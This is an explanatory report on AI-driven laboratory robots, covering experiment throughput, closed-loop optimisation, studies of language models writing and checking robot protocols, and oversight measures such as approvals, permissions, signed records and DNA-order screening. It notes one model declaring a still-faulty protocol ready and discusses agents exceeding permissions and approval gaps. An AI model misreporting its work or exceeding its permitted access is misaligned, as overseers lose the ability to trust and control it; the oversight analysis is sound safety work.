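Robots cannot speed up the biology itself. Mahajan describes a search for cancer drugs in which cells spend 48 hours with a possible drug, then 4 hours with a chemical that shows which cells are alive. If pipetting a plate takes an hour by hand and ten minutes with a robot, the robot shortens a single-plate experiment from 53 hours to just over 52.

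The full search covers 10,000 compounds at eight concentrations each, which fills 834 plates of 96 wells. One person would need about 21 working weeks to pipette them by hand, while a robot running day and night would finish in six days. Pipetting therefore limits the speed of the full search, whereas the small experiment is limited by how fast the cells grow. Both sides of the dispute can be right about different laboratories.

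Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, disagrees with the sceptics. In *The Future of Labs is Autonomous, Not Just Automated*, he argues that the slow manual production of experimental data limits progress more than a lack of ideas or analysis does. According to index.vn's *Ginkgo Bioworks Q1 2026 earnings call highlights*, Kelly told investors that automation could raise a laboratory's available hours from about 40 a week to 168. He accepted that individual protocols might not get shorter, but said that they could start when no scientist was there.

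Working around the clock helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. In the cancer example, each round takes 52 hours. A laboratory that works from nine to five can start one round on Monday morning and another on Wednesday afternoon, while a robot working around the clock could complete three rounds in a week. The robot would work more than four times as many hours but complete only one and a half times as many rounds.

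Preparation also takes time. The university laboratory manager who commented on Mahajan's essay described success in the laboratory as 80 percent preparation, 15 percent documentation and 5 percent execution. This is a rule of thumb, but if it described working time, a robot that did all the bench work instantly would speed up research by only about 5 percent. The manager had set up an AI agent to write protocols and laboratory notes, and estimated after two weeks that it allowed two to three times as much work. AI may therefore speed up some research without a robot. Bench work would then matter more, because if AI halved the time for everything else, execution would rise from 5 percent of the total to almost 10.

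AI can also create more bench work by proposing more experiments than people could do by hand. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how an OpenAI system and Ginkgo's laboratory tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months. They reduced the cost of making a protein by about 40 percent compared with an earlier benchmark. This is good evidence that AI can keep a robotic laboratory busy. But the reactions used the contents of cells rather than living cells, so nobody had to wait for cells to grow between rounds.

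### Testing more drugs or choosing better tests

The slow and expensive part of drug development is testing the drug on patients, which comes after the laboratory work. One reader of Mahajan's essay illustrated this with invented figures for an antibiotic. In the example, automation cuts the cost of laboratory research from $200 million to $50 million, but the clinical trials still cost $1.5 billion. If the drug earns $100 million a year, the company needs more than 15 years to recover its money, so it may never start the trials.

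Most drugs that enter trials also fail, including as many as 97 percent of cancer drugs. Mahajan draws on a 2022 paper by the drug researcher Jack Scannell and colleagues, who argue that laboratory tests often predict poorly what will work in patients. They measure how well a test predicts as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. Raising that correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 can help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

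A simple model shows why. Suppose the candidates' true quality and their test scores both follow a bell curve, and a company picks the candidate with the highest score. The table gives the expected true quality of its choice, in standard deviations above the average candidate:

| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
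| 100,000 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

The better test helps about as much as testing ten times as many candidates when the company starts with 1,000, and roughly a hundred times as many when it starts with 100,000, because each further increase in numbers adds less.

Scannell gives a historical example of the same point. In the 1930s, Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on infected mice and discovered the sulfonamide antibiotics. Seventy years later, the drug company GSK ran 67 automated searches, each testing up to 500,000 compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. None produced a candidate worth taking into trials. The mice were a better test because they showed whether a compound could cure an infection in a living animal.

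Mahajan still sees a use for robots. A company could use them to test drugs whose results in patients are already known, and learn which laboratory tests predict those results. Companies seldom do this now because the work is expensive and tedious and leads to neither a patent nor a publication. Cheaper experiments could make it worthwhile, but the company would have to spend some of its robots' time on drugs it already knows about.

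## How well AI plans, runs and interprets experiments

A laboratory robot can run only a limited number of experiments, so the choice of experiments matters. In a closed loop, software chooses the next experiments after each set of results. Laboratories have used statistical software for this for some years and have more recently tried language models.

### How a closed loop chooses the next experiment

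*Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* describes a loop in which a robot turned stem cells into the pigmented cells that support the retina. The researchers chose the protocol and seven settings that the software could change, such as the concentration of a chemical and how long it stayed on the cells. They also chose a score, the pigmented area in each well. A loop of this kind repeats four steps:

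1. A statistical model predicts the score for each untried combination of settings, and how uncertain that prediction is.
2. A rule uses the predictions to pick the next combinations.
3. The robot runs them, and the laboratory measures the scores.
4. The model takes in the new scores and revises its predictions.

According to the review *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering*, the robot tested 143 of about 200 million possible combinations in 111 days. The cells scored 88 percent higher than the best people had grown by hand.

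The rule in step 2 has to weigh options that look good against options that nobody knows much about. A common choice is expected improvement:

EI = (m − b) × F(z) + s × f(z), where z = (m − b) ÷ s

Here m is the predicted result, s is the uncertainty of the prediction (its standard deviation), and b is the best result so far. F is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, and f is its density. The formula gives the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, counting any result that falls short as zero.

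Suppose the best result so far is 60. Option A has a predicted result of 62 with an uncertainty of 1, so its expected improvement is about 2.0. Option B has a predicted result of 58 with an uncertainty of 10, so its expected improvement is about 3.1. The loop tries option B. Option B has only a 42 percent chance of beating 60, but when it does, the gain averages about 7 points.

If option B then scores 55, the model might revise its prediction for similar settings to 55.5, with an uncertainty of 2. The expected improvement from those settings falls to about 0.01, so the loop tests option A next. If B scores 70 instead, option A has almost no chance of beating it, so the loop keeps testing settings near B.

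Expected improvement is a general statistical method rather than a feature of the Flex, and it can only choose among the settings it is given. A language model can also read the literature and suggest an ingredient that nobody had listed, but it does not normally give a reliable estimate of how uncertain each suggestion is.

### The first language models on Opentrons robots

In April 2023, *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* tested how well GPT-4 and other models could turn plain descriptions into programs for the OT-2. That December, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues presented Coscientist in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. Opentrons cites this Carnegie Mellon system as its example of an autonomous loop.

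Coscientist used GPT-4 as a planner with four commands: search the web, search the equipment's documentation, run code, and run an experiment. The researchers gave it a plate of chemicals and asked for two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms. Coscientist looked up the reactions, picked suitable ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote an OT-2 program. The program used a wrong command name for the heater-shaker, so Coscientist searched the documentation and corrected the name. People moved the plates but made none of the decisions. The corrected program ran, and chemical analysis detected the intended product of both reactions.

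In another test, Coscientist had to use measurements of absorbed light to work out which of three wells held red liquid, which held yellow and which held blue. It succeeded only after a person prompted it to account for how colours absorb light. So the AI planned, wrote code and, with a little help, interpreted simple data. Detecting a product is also a modest standard, because chemists usually want to know how much of it formed.

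### What a fair comparison needs

Coscientist showed that a language model could do this work. To show that AI does it well, researchers must compare it with other methods, because the best result from almost any search improves with time, even if the search picks mixtures at random. A fair test would give the AI, a competent scientist and a standard optimiser the same materials and the same number of wells.

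Repeating measurements reduces the effect of chance but does not eliminate it. If a laboratory measures 1,000 equally good mixtures four times each, and single measurements vary by 17 percent, the averages will vary by half as much, 8.5 percent. The best-looking mixture will still appear about 28 percent better than the rest. Retesting that mixture with fresh samples removes most of this false advantage.

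Researchers also have to count the runs that failed, because three successes in three attempts mean much more than three in thirty. The count should include programs that software rejected or that a person repaired before the robot moved, since someone has to deal with those in ordinary use too.

### Writing the robot's program

*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a group of instruments at Argonne National Laboratory that included an OT-2, a robotic arm, a plate sealer and a plate reader. Six models wrote the commands for an experiment that copies DNA. Five left out the commands to open the heating machine and the plate reader before the arm put a plate inside. A simulation of the laboratory detected the resulting collisions, and all five models corrected their commands within three attempts.

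The simulation checked movements but not biology. The weakest model's protocol passed even though it left out the step that peels the seal off the plate before the measurement, and a researcher had to point out the omission. Asking a model to check its own work was even less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified that its plan put two plates in the same place, but it later declared a protocol ready even though the protocol still pushed plates into closed machines.

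GPT-5 made no mistakes in these commands. It also did best at the earlier stage of planning the liquid transfers, but Hsu and colleagues judged that stage against a protocol that GPT-5 had written and a biologist had approved. This favours GPT-5 wherever there is more than one good way to do the experiment. One protocol from the system ran on the real robots without help. Copied DNA appeared in the test wells but not in the control wells, and the readings were consistent with those from a scientist's manual run.

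*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, compared agents with human biologists. In one test, they wrote an OT-2 program for Gibson assembly, a common method of joining pieces of DNA. Software scored the programs in simulation on whether they used the right volumes, ingredients, equipment and heating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks in all ten attempts. Nine biologists with at least two years of Python experience, working without AI for up to five hours each, averaged 20 percent. They were not required to have used an Opentrons robot, so someone who programs one every week would probably score higher.

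Liu and colleagues then tested OpenAI's older o4-mini-high on a real Flex. A person sent the model photographs of the deck and told it what was in each well and how concentrated the DNA was. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. It often got the exact name of a plate or a gripper command wrong, but when the person pasted in the error message, it consistently fixed the problem on the next try. Nobody changed the program after it loaded.

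Sequencing confirmed that all three runs joined the DNA correctly. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because it saw every error this time, whereas in simulation it did not always test its programs. This is good evidence that AI-written code can carry out a real biology experiment on the Flex. But this was an easy case, because the DNA piece came with the kit as a test sample. Three runs are also too few to establish a high success rate, since a method that works only 37 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding three times in a row.

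### Noticing what goes wrong

Even a correct program fails if someone puts the wrong plate on the deck. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for the Flex at the University of California, Los Angeles. An ordinary webcam outside the robot photographs the deck, and image-recognition software compares the contents of each slot with the layout the protocol needs. The checker returns a result in two to four seconds. In one example, a tip rack was in slot C3 instead of B3, and the checker marked both the empty slot and the misplaced rack.

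The researchers photographed a correctly prepared deck from three positions under two kinds of lighting. The checker classified 97.7 percent of the slots correctly, but each photograph shows 14 slots, and a single error is enough to cause a false alarm. In all 25 photographs taken from one position under one kind of lighting, the checker mistook the same metal block for a tube rack. Nearly a third of all the photographs contained at least one false alarm, and people who see alarms that often may start to ignore them.

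Qiu and colleagues tested the checker in one laboratory on a few workflows. They did not measure how many genuine mistakes it catches, which is what a laboratory would most want to know. The checker cannot stop a run, detect a single missing tip or monitor the pipetting.

In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to catch errors in both the program and the pipetting of an OT-2. A language model first checks the program using 22 written rules, such as changing tips between a DNA sample and a control that should contain no DNA. The test set had 24 programs, 13 with a planted error. All five models tested found every planted error, with or without the rules. The rules mainly reduced false alarms, from 3–8 per model to 1–3. The models also found unplanted errors in two of Opentrons' own tutorial programs, which reused tips when they should not have.

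Pipetting faults were harder to detect. A camera in front of the robot photographs each transfer, and software compares four of the pictures with those of normal transfers. The software caught 23 of 36 planted faults but also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. Faults would be much rarer in ordinary use. If one well in a 96-well plate were faulty, the software would raise about 57 false alarms at these rates and still miss the fault more than a third of the time.

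The live system therefore passes suspicious wells to Claude Opus 4.7, which examines the pictures and decides whether to pause the robot. The results depended heavily on the fault and the liquid:

| Fault | Caught when Claude checks suspicious wells | Caught when Claude checks every well |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tip | 5 of 5 | Not run separately |
| Incomplete release, red or yellow dye | 3 of 5 for each dye | 5 of 5 for each dye |
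| No liquid drawn up, red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Incomplete release, water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Checking every well would cost about $10 a plate, compared with less than $2 for checking only the suspicious ones. It would not solve the problem with water, because a clear liquid in a clear tip barely shows on camera. This is a serious limit in biology, where many liquids are colourless.

### A two-round search on the Flex

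Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has come closest to running a closed loop on the Flex. In *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks*, Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find ways of recovering valuable metals from oil-field wastewater and dissolved magnets. The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the literature and chose which metal to pursue. They then proposed cheap chemicals that would make the metal settle out as a solid, planned 96 experiments at a time and wrote the robot's program.

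People carried the plates from the robot to a centrifuge and then to an instrument that measured the metals. They also corrected the agents in small ways, changing the maximum concentration of one chemical, adding a missing waste bin to the program, and advising that volumes stay above 5 microlitres for precision.

For the wastewater, the agents chose eight conditions with twelve repeats of each. The first batch produced magnesium hydroxide that was 99.4 percent pure and recovered 86 percent of the magnesium. A batch a thousand times larger gave similar results, which suggests that the finding did not depend on the small size of the wells.

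One type of magnet needed a second round of experiments. Samarium made up 22 percent of the metal in the starting liquid and 85 percent in the best solid from the first 96 experiments. A statistical optimiser and the planning agent then chose a new range of concentrations. In the second batch, about the top seventh of wells reached a purity of at least 89 percent. The cutoff for the top seventh in the first batch was about 40 percent.

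The improvement is large, but it is hard to tell how much the optimiser contributed. Many chemists would also have chosen conditions for the second batch similar to those in the best wells of the first, and the researchers did not compare the optimiser's batch with one chosen by a chemist. They described the chemistry as relatively simple and expect human supervision to matter more when there is less guidance in the literature.

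### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The OpenAI project that tested 36,000 mixtures on Ginkgo's carts was a much larger loop. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes six rounds of experiments on making a fluorescent protein from the contents of broken-open bacteria. GPT-5 designed the mixtures for each plate, with four repeats of each mixture, and software checked that the laboratory could make them. GPT-5 then interpreted the results and designed the next round. The project took six months, and the two months that Scientific American reported cover only the last three rounds.

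Besides adjusting concentrations, GPT-5 used its notes on the first round to criticise the variation between repeats, which exceeded 40 percent in some cases. Ginkgo's staff changed several stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17 percent. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients, several of which were in the best mixtures.

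The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe. Smith and colleagues took the $698 from the earlier publication and did not make that recipe again in their own laboratory. Their figures allow a rough breakdown of the saving:

| | Published recipe | Best GPT-5 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Cell extract and DNA, per litre | About $1,530 | About $1,200 |
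| Other ingredients, per litre | About $145 | About $80 |
| Protein made, per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

Most of the cost is cell extract and DNA, and the new mixtures contained less of both. GPT-5 did not choose those amounts, which were the same in every standard reaction. With the same yield and no other changes, using less extract and DNA would have reduced the cost to about $562 a gram. That reduction is half of the total saving. GPT-5's mixture may have kept the yield high with less extract. But after the third round, Ginkgo's staff also improved the extract and the DNA, and GPT-5 gained internet access, data analysis tools and the paper containing the published recipe. The largest jump in performance followed all these changes, so the experiment cannot show how much the AI contributed and how much the staff did.

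The researchers also did not run a standard optimiser or a human team alongside GPT-5. They did retest the best mixtures in tubes that people filled by hand, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. In the small wells that the robots used for the search, the same mixture made only a tenth as much protein, probably because less oxygen reached it.

The researchers found serious design errors in only two of 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every well received only two sugars. The low error rate applies only to designs that had passed the software check. Some did not pass, so GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed.

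OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents the work as a sign that AI models can now propose experiments, run them and learn from the results. That slightly overstates the AI's role in running them, since Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument protocols and prepared and loaded the materials. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations "significant". One limitation is that the best mixtures may not suit other proteins. When the researchers tried one mixture on twelve other proteins, only six were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory stain.

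### Claude's protein designs

Anthropic tested a different skill, designing new proteins that stick to a chosen target. Such proteins, called binders, can be a starting point for drugs. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports on two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. The models received a 16,000-word prompt containing an expert's working knowledge of the task. They then researched each target, installed public design software, ran it for one or two days and delivered 30 ranked designs per target.

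Anthropic's staff chose the targets, refined the prompt in trial runs and interpreted the measurements, but made none of the design decisions in between. Adaptyv and another company, Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed each one or how it had ranked them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) bound their targets. Claude designed at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets with usable results.

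Success varied widely by target. For one target 72 of 90 designs worked, and for another none of 90 did. Claude's ranking was useful, since its first choices bound 49 percent of the time. However, Claude had based the ranking largely on a score from existing prediction software, and that score alone did about as well.

Adaptyv had already run public design competitions on six of the targets, and their results provide a rough human baseline. For one target, the protein RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. The fairest comparison in the study is with the winner of that competition, which Adaptyv remade and measured on the same plate as Claude's designs. Claude's best design bound more than ten times as tightly as the winner.

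The overall success rates are harder to compare. Shanehsazzadeh says the comparison is "not a controlled benchmark", because the competitions had different rules and budgets, and Claude's reading list included reports or results from four of them. The competition average also mixes strong and weak methods. On a protein from the Nipah virus, 21 percent of Claude's designs worked, compared with 10 percent of the entries. But Asimov Press' *How to Design Antibodies* reports that in that competition, 8 of 9 designs from one tool, Mosaic, worked, compared with 1 percent of those from another, BoltzGen.

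Adaptyv Bio says Claude matches or exceeds human experts on many tasks. Testing that directly would require giving expert designers the same targets, computing budget (up to $10,000 for a single target) and deadline as Claude, then testing all the proteins together.

The experiment also had only one round, with no measurements sent back to Claude for a second attempt. More rounds would be possible but slow. Laboratory testing still takes weeks, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Twist needed just under three weeks for the 1,260 designs, according to Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*. Claude's part took at most two days, so a faster AI would hardly shorten each round.

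### Which results apply to the Flex

Only three of these projects used a Flex:

| Work | Equipment | What the AI did | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Flex; OT-2 in simulation | Wrote code | Nine biologists, in simulation only |
| Qiu and colleagues | Flex | Checked the deck | The known layout |
| Ritchhart and colleagues | Flex | Planned, wrote code, chose a second round | No human or other optimiser |
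| Boiko and colleagues | OT-2 | Planned, wrote code, interpreted simple data | No chemist running the same reactions |
| Hsu and colleagues | OT-2 and other instruments | Planned, wrote code | Other AI models, one manual test |
| Setty and colleagues | OT-2 | Checked code, noticed pipetting faults | Planted errors |
| Smith and colleagues | Ginkgo's carts | Planned, interpreted data | A published recipe |
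| Shanehsazzadeh | Adaptyv's and Twist's laboratories | Designed and ranked proteins | Competition entries |

Some of these abilities should carry over to the Flex better than others. A language model that can choose good mixtures for Ginkgo's machines can choose them for any robot that can dispense them accurately. Ginkgo's mixtures would be hard for the Flex to dispense accurately, because each reaction was only 20 microlitres and contained many ingredients, and the Flex's errors are largest at volumes of around 1 microlitre. Ginkgo dispensed most of the ingredients with a machine that moves droplets by sound.

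Code transfers less directly because the Flex cannot run OT-2 programs unchanged, but the three DNA assemblies suggest that a model can adapt when given the error messages. Fault detection would need new tests because the Flex has a different enclosure and camera position. Unlike the OT-2, it also has pressure sensors, which might reveal an empty tip that a camera cannot detect. Combining the sensors with a camera could work better than either alone, particularly with clear liquids, but none of these projects tried it.

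## Who checks what an AI asks a laboratory robot to do

During Ginkgo's work with GPT-5, the model also wrote entries in the laboratory notebook. In NPR's June 2026 report *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*, Reshma Shetty recalled seeing the first entry as a "wild moment". Shetty and Jason Kelly stressed that people still have to provide the right questions and constraints. Drew Endy, a bioengineering researcher at Stanford, warned that AI could let people with little or no scientific training run experiments with questionable goals.

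A laboratory robot can contribute to harm in at least three ways. A faulty protocol can spoil samples or mislead researchers. An intruder, or software that exceeds its permissions, can take control of a robot connected to a network. A robot can also help someone do dangerous biology, even if the protocol is correct and the user has a valid login. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that equipment safety and biosecurity need separate controls, because preventing collisions does not prevent the misuse of biology.

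| Check | Risk it mainly reduces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the protocol | Spoiled samples, misleading results | Mistakes that break no rule, wrong liquids on the deck |
| User permissions | Unauthorised use | Stolen passwords, misuse by authorised people |
| Signed records | Hidden changes, unauthorised use | Whether the experiment is sound or safe |
| A person's approval | All three, if the person understands the plan | Whatever the person does not notice |
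| Screening of DNA orders | Dangerous biology | Buyers outside the rules, the purpose of the experiment |

### Reviewing the protocol

Software can check part of a protocol before the robot moves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that stores physical limits, such as how much each container holds, how fast a shaker may turn and which chemicals must not mix. VERID simulates each protocol and blocks any that would break a limit. In *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), validation errors go back to the AI agent that wrote the protocol, which corrects them.

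These limits protect the equipment better than the results. The faulty dilution that left twice as much liquid in its last column would stay within them, because the wells had room for the extra liquid. VERID does help people investigate a bad run afterwards by matching each line of the program with video of the robot and a history of each well's contents.

### Approving one step or a whole campaign

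The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* needs a person's approval for any action that changes something, but it can look up the state of a device without asking. How well this works depends on how much each approval covers. The twelve-column dilution described earlier takes 68 commands. Someone who had to approve each one would probably soon stop reading them, but approving the whole protocol at once means having to spot any mistake before it runs.

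Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the Acceleration Consortium in Toronto tested a broader kind of approval in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. Their agent compared ways of making a dye, using an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its molecules. The agent first drafted limits for the whole campaign, including its goal, the wells it could measure and the number of injections, each measuring one sample. A researcher approved the limits and separately switched on the agent's access to the instrument. The agent could then choose, run and interpret measurements without asking again, but the researcher could stop it at any time.

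The software automatically refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes, including one made before the researcher had switched on access. Later, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. It flagged two wells as possible failed transfers, and chemists confirmed its judgement.

The test also revealed a weakness in the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign's record without passing through that process. This did no harm, and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But if people can change limits this way, the laboratory cannot be sure that anyone reviewed the limits the agent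 is following.

This was also a fairly forgiving task, because people had already prepared the samples. An agent running a Flex would mix and discard liquids, and it could not unmix them if the plan were wrong.

### Keeping intruders and agents within bounds

Permissions determine which people and programs can use a robot and what each can do with it. *Safe-SDL* (2026) gives the example of Emerald Cloud Lab, whose customers run its laboratory equipment over the internet. The company verifies users' identities, encrypts communications and checks commands against the definitions of authorised experiments.

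An AI agent needs its own limits because it may try something its user never intended. Tecan, the laboratory automation company, is developing agent control of its equipment with NVIDIA's OpenShell software. NVIDIA describes OpenShell as an early preview and says it checks each action against a policy before the action reaches the host computer. An agent might have permission to install a verified add-on but not to run an unreviewed program. A Tecan manager told R&D World that AI hallucinations, meaning false output that looks plausible, become "very important" in a laboratory. OpenShell's rules can stop an agent from running a forbidden program, but they would not catch a wrong volume in a permitted one.

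Congress may also act on the security of connected equipment. In September 2026, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, do more to protect biotechnology (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*). Biotechnology has no critical infrastructure designation of its own, but the bill's sponsors want it to have protection similar to that of designated sectors.

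### Opentrons' Compliance Ready Software

In May 2026, Opentrons (2026) announced Compliance Ready Software, an optional system for Flex robots in regulated laboratories. Each user logs in with unique credentials, and their role determines what they can operate or change. The robot records who acted, what ran and when, and adds a cryptographic signature to the record. Such a signature is a code calculated from the record and a secret key, so it no longer matches if someone without the key alters the record.

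Opentrons calls the records "tamper-proof", although a signature reveals a change rather than preventing it. The records stay on each robot, under the laboratory's management, so the laboratory is responsible for not losing them.

Activation is irreversible, so nobody can switch the controls off later, even for a single run. It also permanently disables SSH and Jupyter, which programmers use to run commands on the robot from another computer, but which an intruder could also use. The announcement does not specify whether an outside AI agent, such as the one in the planned HighRes workflow, could control a robot in this mode.

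Opentrons designed the software around 21 CFR Part 11, the US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records and signatures. The rule sets conditions for using computer records in place of paper ones. For example, according to a compliance table from Sigma-Aldrich, a laboratory supplier, a laboratory must be able to give inspectors accurate and complete copies of its records, and must protect them so that it can retrieve them throughout the required storage period.

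Opentrons' statement that records "cannot be copied" would conflict with the first condition if taken literally. The company is probably referring to another part of the rule, which aims to stop people from falsifying a record by copying a signature into it from another record.

To be compliant, a laboratory that buys the software must still write its own operating procedures and show that each workflow is reliable. Opentrons offers the system for drug research, preclinical safety studies and laboratories that support clinical trials, but not for manufacturing medicines. In a brochure, Opentrons lists set-up, activation and training at $14,975, which would add about a quarter to the price of the basic sequencing package. Opentrons says the total cost of ownership is about one-fifth that of purpose-built regulated systems, but gives no calculation.

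Both the company and The Robot Report said general release was due in August 2026. The brochure lists a part number and a price, which suggests that customers can order the system but does not prove that deliveries have begun.

### What a signed record leaves out

Suppose a researcher in a regulated laboratory asks OpentronsAI for the six-column dilution, overlooks the extra liquid in the faulty program and starts the run. The record would show the correct name, program and time, with a valid signature, but the result would be wrong.

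Once somebody notices a problem, the laboratory can use the record to find every other run of the same program and recheck those results. The record also makes it easier to trace an employee who used the robot without permission, which may discourage people from trying. But it contains no judgement about the purpose of the work, so a dangerous experiment would be recorded in the same way as a routine one.

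AI also makes a user's name less informative, because the person who started the run may have written the protocol, corrected an AI's draft or approved a draft without reading it. To know which, the laboratory would also have to keep the original request, the AI's draft and any later edits. The Toronto system stores conversations, the agent's actions and successive versions of its plans, which would help.

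### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as text. Screening an order means comparing the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer is legitimate. This happens before the DNA reaches a robot.

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice. It later made screening a condition of federal funding, but an executive order in mid-2025 left that requirement's future uncertain.

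On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from approved suppliers. The suppliers must:

- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of a sequence, with a service that the standards agency NIST has verified
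- verify customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A laboratory can lose its funding immediately for a violation and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

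Laboratories do not yet have to follow all of the policy, because the government is phasing it in until October 2027. On 30 November 2026, CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* was still advising institutions on how to prepare before the purchasing deadlines.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Opentrons sells to both drug companies and universities, so two of its customers could run the same experiment on identical robots, and only the one with federal money would have to buy from an approved supplier. Many suppliers may screen all customers anyway, but the policy does not require them to.

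NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. A law of some kind has broad support. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces a June open letter calling for mandatory screening. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

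Biosecurity researchers see the policy as useful but incomplete. Wang Fang (2026) gives three of their views in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting by *Science*. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but criticised its vague wording and its restriction to federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover synthesizers already in use.

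*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes screening efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand that parallel those in the United States. It suggests that American rules could spread because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

However well a supplier screens DNA orders, it sees only the sequence, not the experiment. In *OmnyraCloud*, Mathew therefore proposes screening the protocol. The prototype accepts several formats, including Opentrons' Python programs, and uses a language model to assess the risk of the whole workflow. This might suit a cloud laboratory, whose staff can ask customers about their materials. Assessing the risk is harder on a stand-alone robot, because its program may specify volumes and positions without reliably identifying the liquids. Screening DNA orders cannot fill this gap, because the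 new US policy does not cover most other reagents.

### Deciding whether the work should happen

A separate US policy from July 2026 deals more directly with whether research should go ahead. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, everyone involved in federally funded research must review that research and attest that it does not fall into a prohibited category before funding or work can proceed. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that some projects, including those that may make biological agents more harmful, will need an independent assessment.

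Reviewers can provide this judgement, which a login or a signed record cannot. But they assess the project in front of them, and an AI agent may propose different experiments after each set of results. Someone then has to notice if the work has moved beyond what the reviewers approved. Campaign limits like those in Toronto could help if they specified which changes require a new review.

### Open robots or tighter restrictions

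One argument for open robots and shared protocols is that they give more people access to science. Kelly told NPR that science could become more democratic, and predicted a "culture clash" when "everyday people can ask scientific questions". Sharing also exposes mistakes, such as the reused tips in Opentrons' own tutorials, and makes experiments easier to repeat. Opentrons' planned protocol library could extend these benefits.

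The argument for restrictions is that the same features help people with bad intentions. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for automated research, warns that automation makes misuse easier as well as legitimate work. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, was concerned that cloud laboratories could let people outsource expertise they lack, and noted that most of them, but not all, screened orders. Remote laboratories are also harder to supervise, and SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute, analysed how they complicate export controls. The roadmap mentions proposals for identity checks on customers and a security consortium of cloud laboratories.

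*No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people overstate the present danger. Its author counts only a handful of commercial cloud laboratories, and says their staff work closely with customers and ask what an experiment is for. A researcher can buy a liquid handler for $16,000, but still needs to understand the biology. The author does support building safeguards now, before automation improves.

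Part of this reassurance is already weaker, because a lack of programming skill is now much less of an obstacle. In the tests described earlier, AI agents wrote better OT-2 programs than nine biologists did. Those tests did not show that an untrained person could obtain the right materials, prepare them properly or recognise a failed experiment.

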